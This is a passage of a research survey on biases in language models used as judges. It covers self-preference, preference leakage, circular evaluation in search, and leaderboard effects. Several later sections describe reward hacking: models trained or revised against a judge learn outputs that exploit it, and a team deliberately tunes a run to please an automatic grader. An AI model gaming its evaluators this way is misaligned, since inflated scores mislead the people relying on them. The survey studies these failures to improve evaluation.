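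More capable models are not necessarily less biased. The JudgeBench results show that they check answers more accurately, but a product description or a story has no correct answer to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also strongly prefer markdown, which shows that capable judges can reward presentation more than people do.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell from a single text whether a person or a model wrote it. This ability could counteract the preference for machine-like style. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that a judge would mark machine-written text down if it treated its own guess about the author like an authorship label. A 2026 judge could therefore favour either human-written or machine-written text, possibly depending on whether its prompt draws attention to authorship.

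## Preference for the judge's own output and that of related models

LLM judges often grade their own output. For example, a researcher may test a new method on GPT-4o and then use GPT-4o to grade the results, or compare five models and use one of them as the judge. This risks self-preference, where a judge rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. A judge that often picks its own output is not necessarily biased, because a strong model may often have written the better answer.

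### Recognition and familiar wording

The early evidence comes from Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now outdated. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had these models summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one from another source and asked either which was better or which it had written. They averaged the answers over both orders because position bias was severe. Changing the order reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences and 89% of Llama 2's.

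GPT-4 identified its own summary from a pair with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. When given only one summary, GPT-4 nearly always labeled it as not its own, even when GPT-4 had written it.

The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The experiment had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but the judges' preferences contradicted each other. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's in 55%, the two shares add up to 125%. The true shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrates its own summaries, although the sum does not show which.

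To test whether recognising its own text causes a model to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training in recognising their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the models' accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their accuracy. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels of two summaries.

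The paper acknowledges that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices in general, which could raise both measures.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offer an explanation of self-preference that does not require a judge to recognise its own text. They argue that judges favour text that is predictable to them (low-perplexity text), whoever wrote it. A model generates words it considers probable, so its own answers are usually predictable to it, and it would favour them for that reason.

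If this explanation is right, self-preference is largely a special case of the preference for familiar wording that also affects comparisons of machine-written and human-written text. Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product, abstract and film experiments fits this explanation, since the judges showed no detectable extra preference for their own text over other models' text. A researcher who only wants fair scores needs to know the cause mainly to choose a remedy, since hiding the author's name cannot help if the judge responds to the wording.

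### Measuring self-preference

A measure of self-preference has to subtract the votes that a judge's answers deserve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define it as

bias = rate of voting for oneself − rate of truly being better

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 100 pairs, and its own is better in 60 of them. It picks its own answer in 90% of those 60 pairs and in 65% of the other 40. That is 54 correct choices and 26 wrong ones, so it picks its own answer in 80% of all pairs. The bias is 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points.

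The same 20 points are the difference between two kinds of error. The judge wrongly voted for its own answers 26 times and wrongly withheld its vote from them 6 times. These errors offset each other, so a judge can have a bias near zero and still make many mistakes about its own answers.

To tell which answer is better, researchers need a standard independent of the judge. In mathematics and programming, they can check the result or run the code, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such tasks. For open-ended answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three models that were not in the comparison: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This verdict agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

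One of their comparisons shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, though a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that it favoured them.

But the formula can also give a positive bias for a judge that doesn't prefer its own answers. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones and guesses will choose its own answer in 50% of pairs. If its answers are better in 10% of pairs, its measured bias is 40 points. Chen and colleagues report a bias close to this, 41.7 points, for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which they compared with Llama 3.1 70B. The 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of 2.1 points, and they concluded that larger models favour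 themselves less.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to distinguish self-preference from uncertainty. They start with the pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, since it can win undeserved votes only in those pairs. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that also loses to the same opponent, and have the judge vote again.

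In the example above, the judge voted for its own inferior answers 65% of the time. If it also votes for the other model's inferior answers 60% of the time, most of the 65% comes from the difficulty of judging these questions, and only 5 points come from self-preference. Since the judge's own answer is the inferior one in 40 of the 100 pairs, self-preference accounts for about 2 votes out of 100, far below the original bias figure of 20 points.

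The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 9 datasets and 16 models. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or voted for its own inferior answers less often than for the replacements. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Material | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
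|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple-choice questions | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple-choice questions | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
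| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The first row confirms that the 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B were an artefact. The model voted for inferior answers half the time, whether or not they were its own. With the control in place, self-preference increases with model size instead of decreasing. On the multiple-choice questions, the excess rises through the Qwen2.5 models from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 points at 72 billion.

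A real effect therefore remains in some judges on some tasks. Seven of the eleven judges still favoured their own wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions, and all the judges tested on translation and truthfulness still showed a significant excess of 3 to 12 points. In mathematics, only two of eleven did, and those two results are based on 24 and 20 wrong answers.

A judge might vote for its own wrong answer only because it would give the same answer again. For example, the right choice might be A, the judge's original answer C, and the replacement answer B. If the judge would still choose C, it will vote for C more often than for B, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

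The control only ensures that the original and the replacement both lose to the same opponent, so one may still be much better than the other. This matters most for the news summaries, which come from the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, because the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 may have voted for the replacements more often because they were better, in which case the −22.8 points do not show that it was biased against itself. The result still removes much of the support that the 2024 experiment seemed to give to self-preference.

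GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, and panels of models did the same for the other open-ended tasks, so errors in those labels also affect the results. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier.

### Capable judges that still favour themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) got different results with somewhat newer models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

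Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, one its own and one from another model. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted a vote for the judge's own answer only if the judge chose it both times. They then subtracted a baseline from the share of such votes. They had measured this baseline in the same way on pairs without the judge's own answers.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias towards its own answers, choosing them in 74.1% of pairs compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against its own answers, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points.

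A model that is good at judging can still be biased toward its own output. Yang and colleagues tested judging ability by giving each model 100 pairs of answers in which one had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer most often, in 87% of pairs, but it also had the largest bias. An older version of DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer in 82% of pairs and had a bias of only 2.4 points.

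This study does not use the control of Roytburg and colleagues, but its design avoids the problem of the guessing judge in another way, because a judge that guesses would choose its own answer in both orders about as often as any other. However, by Yang and colleagues' own definition, subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although they claim that it does.

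Each pair in the baseline is counted twice, once with each answer as the target. A pair yields one success in two if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and none if its choice changes with the order. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, so apart from sampling error it cannot exceed 50%, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that favors bullet points and always writes them will choose its own answers far more often than the baseline rate, even if it would favor any other author's bullet points just as much.

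The replacement control does not fully separate self-preference from a preference for a particular style either, since the replacement answer may lack the features that the judge favors. Both studies can show that a judge favors its own answers, but they leave open whether it would favor a good imitation as much.

The scores that defined equal quality were also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit, so some pairs counted as equal will have contained a better and a worse answer. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched that of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

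Some of the individual figures also call for caution because four models picked the clearly better answer in only 51% to 55% of the test pairs, which is close to guessing. They include DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which are otherwise capable, so a prompt that asked for a single letter may not have suited them.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also unfairly favor another model that was trained on the judge's answers. Many small models are trained on the output of larger ones. For example, a research group might have GPT-4o answer several thousand requests, train a small open model on those answers, and then use GPT-4o to compare the small model with a competitor.

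A small model trained on GPT-4o's answers learns their phrasing, layout and order of points as well as their content. If GPT-4o favours these features when it acts as the judge, the small model gains votes that a competitor trained on another model's answers does not. Someone who looked only at the names would not notice the conflict of interest, because the judge and the system under test are different models.

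Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data written by a model related to the judge, a problem they call preference leakage. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one was made by further training the other, or if both belong to the same family. The bias appeared across several judges and benchmarks.

Preference leakage is easier to measure than self-preference in one respect, because nobody has to know which answer is better. A researcher can train two copies of the same small model, one on answers from model A and one on answers from model B, and have both A and B judge the same pairs of outputs. In an invented example, A picks the copy trained on its own answers in 60% of pairs, while B picks that copy in 40%.

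Both judges read the same texts, so a difference in quality cannot explain the 20-point gap. If the two students are equally good, each judge gave its own student 10 more wins per 100 pairs than the 50 it should have received. Otherwise, the test cannot show how much of the gap comes from each judge.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that shared training data matters. When they trained two different models on the same dataset, both models' self-preference went down. The training may have made the models' answers more alike, leaving each judge with less of its own style to favour.

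The evidence that judges favour output from related models is weaker. If judges strongly favoured such output, Roytburg and colleagues' control would understate self-preference whenever the replacement answer came from the judge's own family. They repeated the analysis without such replacements and found little change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a judge's preference for its own output from a preference for its family's output.

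A researcher who trains a model can avoid the problem by choosing a judge unrelated to the source of the training data, and by naming that source in the paper. This is harder with other people's models, because developers often do not disclose which models' outputs they trained on, and a web-scale dataset collected since 2023 will contain text from many models.

### Author labels and trained character

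If judges favoured their own text because they knew who wrote it, a label with the judge's name should be enough to raise a text's score. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024, with mixed results. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the labels were swapped. The labels made no clear difference for those two models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

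*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, November 2026) had three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, score the writing quality of four unpublished texts by Popov from 0 to 10. The texts stayed the same while the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Each combination was repeated 152 times, which made even very small effects measurable.

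The judges showed no consistent preference for texts labelled with their own name. Compared with a rival's name, the judge's own name changed the average score by −0.04 points for the GPT model, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. But small averages can hide much larger effects in opposite directions on individual texts. Claude gave one text 0.75 points more under its own name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points less.

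Popov then had the three model families write 90 texts, to compare the effect of the label with that of the writing itself. Popov estimated how generous each judge was and how well each family wrote, using only the six combinations in which judge and writer came from different families. From these estimates, Popov predicted the score each judge would give its own family's unlabelled texts if it had no self-preference. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is the self-preference.

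| Judge | Extra points for its own family's text, without a label | Extra points for its own label on that text, compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The text influenced all three judges much more than the name on it. This favours an explanation based on wording, although a judge could in principle also recognise its own unlabelled text. Claude's negative result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, who found that an earlier Sonnet model had the strongest bias against itself. These results suggest that not every judge inflates the scores of its own text.

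The prediction assumes that a family's texts differ in quality by the same amount for every judge. If Gemini gives higher scores simply because texts have a kind of structure that Gemini models also produce, Popov's method counts this as self-preference. That is acceptable for checking whether Gemini can fairly compare Gemini models with their rivals, but it does little to identify the cause of the preference.

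A label's effect also depends on how the text reaches the judge. In one small test with a single document, Claude scored the text 0.69 points higher under its own name than without a label when the text was part of the prompt. When Claude opened the same document as a file, its own name lowered the score by 0.28 points. Popov calls this test exploratory, but it is a reason to test a judge in the software it will grade in.

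Training can also give a model a character, and a judge might favour text from models that share its character. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garg (2026) trained language models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. The choice of judge can therefore shift scores considerably even when self-preference is small.

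### Rewording the answers

One way to reduce self-preference is to change a text's wording before the judge sees it, since the wording seems to matter more than the name attached to it. Feng (2025) proposes this in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*. In related experiments, Mahbub and Feng paraphrased answers to reading-comprehension questions and replaced words with synonyms.

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. When that style was "attractive", the measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B. According to their checks, the rewriting hardly changed the meaning.

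These may partly be reductions in something other than self-preference. Under the measure used, a weak judge's guesses can look like bias, and Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly weak judge. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading-comprehension setup, two of the three judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for another model's. Only Llama 4 Scout still voted for its own more often, by 6.5 points.

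Rewriting removes real differences in style, so it is unsuitable for a study of writing quality, and it may introduce or correct errors. The rewritten answers take on the style of the model that rewrote them, so that model should be neither the judge nor one of the systems under test.

### Changing how the judge decides

Warning a judge about self-preference seems to do little. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The warning corrected none of the cases in which the model unjustifiably preferred its own summary. The paper's alternative was activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text.

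The researchers collected these numbers, called activations, from cases where the judge chose its own output against the verdict of three other models, and from cases without this bias. They averaged each set, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and added it to the judge's activations during new comparisons. They also computed a direction by optimisation, searching for the change that made an unbiased answer most likely.

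When the authors' names were hidden, both methods changed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, but they also changed many correct votes. The last column of the table shows the published rates applied to the earlier example of 100 pairs, in which the judge cast 26 unjustified and 54 justified votes for itself, and 14 correct votes for the other model.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself changed | Justified votes for itself changed | Correct votes for the other model changed | Votes corrected and spoiled in the example |
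|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on labelled votes | 49% | 11% | 8% | 13 corrected, 7 spoiled |
| Steering, optimised direction | 97% | 47% | 50% | 25 corrected, 32 spoiled |
| Steering, averaged direction | 97% | 87% | 23% | 25 corrected, 50 spoiled |

In this example, steering makes the judge worse overall. Steering with the averaged direction changes the judge's justified votes for its own answers almost as often as its unjustified ones, so it mostly makes the judge less likely to choose its own answers, whatever their quality. Extra training corrects fewer votes but improves the judge overall, probably because it used examples of all three kinds of vote. Both approaches require access to a model's internals or the ability to train it, which many users of commercial judges don't have.

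Any researcher can try to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's prompt. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. In the four models they selected for strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

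Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict is a less dependable way to reduce self-preference. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it sometimes slightly increased the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

### Judges from outside the comparison

The simplest way to avoid self-preference is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers. If a study compares models from OpenAI and Google, a judge from Anthropic has no output of its own to favour. If every model strong enough to judge is already being compared, several of them can judge, each scoring only the pairs that don't contain its own answers.

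A judge that is not one of the systems being compared may still favor one of them, either because that system's output happens to match the judge's preferences or because the two models are related through training data, as in preference leakage. Using judges from several developers makes it less likely that one such bias decides the result, but it does not remove preferences that the judges share.

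*UDA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, proposes a method that adjusts judges' verdicts to reduce disagreement between them, without using human labels. This can reduce biases that differ from judge to judge, including each judge's preference for its own output. But if most of the judges favour the same system for the same bad reason, bringing them into agreement will preserve the error, and only labels from outside the group can reveal it.

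## How judge errors distort research findings

An error that most judges share does the most damage when researchers used the judge to help build the system it grades, because the system may then contain the same error. Judge errors also produce false findings when researchers tune a system until a judge gives it a high score, or use a model's labels in a statistical test.

### Search systems that contain their own judge

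The best-documented case comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. To score a search system, researchers need an answer key that records which documents are relevant to each query. At TREC, an evaluation campaign that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run every year since 1991, research groups submit ranked lists of documents, called runs. Human assessors then create the key by reading and judging the documents near the top of each list. A typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

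A language model can write an answer key much faster than people can. Researchers check such a key by ranking search systems with the model's labels and again with human labels, then comparing the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) reported a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5's labels, but warned that such an evaluation could become circular because a model that grades documents could also rank them. The organisers of a 2024 TREC task obtained 0.89 with UMBRELA, a program that prompts a language model to grade passages, and concluded that its grades could replace human ones.

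Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed this conclusion with data from the same task. They recalculated tau for the stronger systems only. To simulate a future in which every system uses UMBRELA, they also reordered each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the runs with those same grades.

| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
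|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Even for the original runs, much of the agreement came from weak systems, which are easy to tell apart from strong ones. But a paper that proposes a new method has to compare it with the best existing ones, and among the top 20 systems, UMBRELA and the human assessors differed on which was better in 24% of pairs.

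### Real gains that look too large

A system that satisfies the judge may also be better for people, and the evidence supports this. When Clarke and Dietz scored the reordered runs with human labels, the runs had consistently improved. In the competition, their team used a language model to reorder a baseline run, which moved it from ninth to fourth place under human assessment. Developers therefore have a good reason to put a judge inside their systems.

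The judge's scores still overstated the result. After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. With human labels, the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The near-perfect scores were almost guaranteed because each system had sorted its passages by the same grades that UMBRELA then used to score it.

In an invented example, reordering raises a system's score from 0.65 to 0.70 with human labels and from 0.75 to 0.96 with the judge's labels. The improvement is real, but the judge's labels make it look about four times as large. They also make it seem that the system has almost no room left to improve.

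The simulation is much stronger evidence that circular evaluation inflates scores than that it misorders the best systems. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and human assessors ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%, and among the top five they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. But among the top 20, the share rose only from 24% to 28%, and the assessors had labelled only 27 queries. Reordering every run by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank.

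A developer can also exploit the judge on purpose. Clarke and Dietz describe a run their team designed to do this. They pooled documents from 15 preliminary runs, graded them with GPT-4o, and ranked them mainly by those grades. The run placed fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment.

### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff makes a more basic objection to answer keys written by a model. A program that decides whether a document is relevant makes the same prediction whether it is ranking search results or grading them. If the model were the best available at judging relevance, the search system could use it too. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports the comparison. It used existing ranking programs as judges and found that most of what researchers knew about them as rankers still held.

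When the answer key comes from a current language model, that model's ability limits what the evaluation can detect. If a new system finds a relevant document that the model wrongly labelled irrelevant, the key counts this as a mistake. A better system can therefore score lower than one that repeats the model's errors.

In an extreme case, published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues randomly chose documents that the competing systems had retrieved and labelled them relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Later researchers explained that the random choice favoured documents that many systems had found, so systems scored higher when their results resembled those of other systems.

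Human answer keys also impose a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts. But search systems exist to serve people, so human judgment is a more sensible ideal than an older model's. Soboroff also allows an exception for a model that has more information than the systems it grades, such as one trained on human labels for the same queries. A reference answer gives a judge a similar advantage. The ceiling also matters less for answers that are easier to check than to produce.

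### Circularity without cheating

Developers can accidentally make an evaluation circular by choosing a model related to the judge, writing prompts similar to the judge's, or training on data from the judge, which causes the preference leakage described earlier. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such overlap could raise a system's score. Their system wrote reports with citations, and a judge called AutoArgue checked each report for facts on a human-written list.

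In one version, the system ran AutoArgue's prompts on its sentences and discarded those that failed. In another, it received the human-written list of questions, to simulate a system that had guessed every item. Dietz and colleagues found that such knowledge could lead to near-perfect scores. A system can also guess some items without a leak. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, their system wrote a question about a court award that was also on the human-written list. Such a list therefore offers less protection if a model can predict its items.

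*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that judge errors can spread through a whole field. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build the judge's signal into their next systems because it helps. Those systems share the judge's errors, so the earlier agreement no longer applies, even though the scores still look good.

The article argues that panels, secret prompts and judges from other model families cannot solve this problem, because developers can build into a system anything that evaluators can build into a judge. That is true in principle, though a secret judge is still harder to imitate than a public one. The article recommends collecting new human judgments on the current systems in every evaluation cycle. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) also advises against using a judge if the systems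 under test may contain the same or a closely related procedure.

### Tuning a system to please the judge

A system does not have to contain the judge to take on its errors. Developers often try many versions of a prompt or model and keep the one with the highest score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such a score into three parts:

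judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Choosing the prompt with the highest score favors prompts whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts, and noise shifts each score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 5.6 points above the true level on average. Testing the winning prompt again on new items exposes this error, because the new noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

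A second test on new items does not remove bias if the same judge scores them. If the judge adds points for bulleted lists, versions with lists will tend to win each round, and the winner will get the same bonus on the new items. Early rounds may also improve quality, because obvious faults are easy to fix. Later, it may be easier to find a change that the judge overrates than one that improves the text. The score then keeps rising after quality has stopped, which researchers call reward hacking.

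*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with human ratings over repeated revisions of 23 college application essays, all originally written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and another copy revised the essay. Three raters with a background in the humanities scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

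When GPT-3.5 both revised the essays and judged them, its scores for the original essays were similar to those of the human raters. Its scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the later rounds. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

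The shared conversation was part of the cause. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay without the earlier versions and feedback gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A researcher who uses a model to revise text should therefore at least score the final version in a new conversation. Both models are now old, so the effect may be a different size in current ones.

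### When a stronger judge is fooled too

Training changes a model much more than five rounds of feedback do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to earn high scores from the small judges. When the small judges gave a score immediately, their scores for the trained models kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

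Systems trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring learned a formula that exploited the judges. The larger model also gave these systems high scores, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. One of the systems, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are much stronger models. The study had no human ratings.

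The result matters for the common safeguard of checking progress with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring the system every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning sign, but a constant gap may only mean that one judge generally gives higher scores.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an even stricter check, counting a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. These methods can reveal errors peculiar to the training judge, but no panel can reveal errors that all its judges share, such as those the Llama model exploited.

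A judge can agree with people on ordinary material and still be unsuitable for tuning a system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had judges choose among several attempts to read the same table, and compared their choices with a fixed correct version. The judges were weak guides on both datasets, although the usual evidence had suggested they were sound. Tuning depends on choosing between nearly identical attempts, and a good average can hide errors in those choices.

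Researchers can also overfit the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on ten cases and ended up fitting those cases rather than human judgment in general. The paper also describes an automatic optimiser that learned to imitate the keywords its judge rewarded, without being directed to that weakness.

### Leaderboards that reflect the judge's taste

Developers want to rank highly on leaderboards, so they have a reason to build systems that suit the judge's preferences. The ranking can depend heavily on which judge the organisers choose. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges compare answers from nine systems, using 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders.

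For 23 pairs of systems, the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. The last column of the table shows for how many of these pairs each judge also found a significant winner, and how many of those winners matched the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Tau with the voters' ranking | Significant verdicts that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
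| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

A researcher who used GPT-6 Luna to compare two of these systems would have reached the wrong conclusion in half of the cases that looked significant. Collecting more verdicts would not have fixed this, because on 16 of 23 pairs, Luna's verdicts did not reliably match the voters' preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 contests.

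Repeating the comparison with a judge from another company helped only when one judge was poor. A researcher who accepted only the conclusions on which Luna and Claude Haiku agreed would have been right in seven of eight cases, but would have had no conclusion for the other 15 of the 23 comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 comparisons, including the one that both got wrong. Without human labels, the researcher could not know which situation applied.

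The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out contests in which the voter called a tie, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The ranking also covers only nine systems, so a few swapped pairs change tau considerably. The voters' preferences are not necessarily correct, either. The two low-cost judges at the top of the table match Arena users' preferences more closely than Claude Opus 5.5 does, but they may not be better at recognising a good answer.

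Some of the judges' preferences varied with the company that made the system. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than the voters did, while Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. A leaderboard based on these judges, alone or together, would disadvantage those two companies, and a developer could rise on it by imitating the style of the favoured systems.

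*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a leaderboard needs at least one part that does not depend on a judge, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the systems or the judge. For software agents, this part can be an automatic check of the agent's actions. One such checker had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95 on 450 hand-labelled cases. Writing quality has no equivalent check, so a leaderboard for writing would need human ratings.

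### Labels that feed a statistical test

Many studies use a model's labels as data. A political scientist might have a model label sentences from party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether the share of left-wing sentences differs between two parties. Judging a system's outputs is one kind of text annotation, and a study that has a model label two chatbots' answers as polite or impolite and compares the shares runs the same kind of test.

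Labels can be 90% accurate overall and still produce a false finding. Suppose two groges each contain 500 texts, and 30% of the texts in each are complaints. A model recognises 90% of the complaints in both groups. It also mislabels 5% of the other texts as complaints in the first group but 15% in the second, perhaps because the second group uses blunter language. The model therefore labels 30.5% of the first group and 37.5% of the second as complaints, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.02). With 5,000 texts per group, the false difference would look far more certain. A different prompt might avoid the extra errors in the second group, which would remove the difference.

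Errors that affect both groups equally tend to hide real differences. If the true shares are 30% and 38%, correct labels give a significant result (p ≈ 0.008). Labels from a model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 shrink the gap from 8 points to 5.6, which is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.07).

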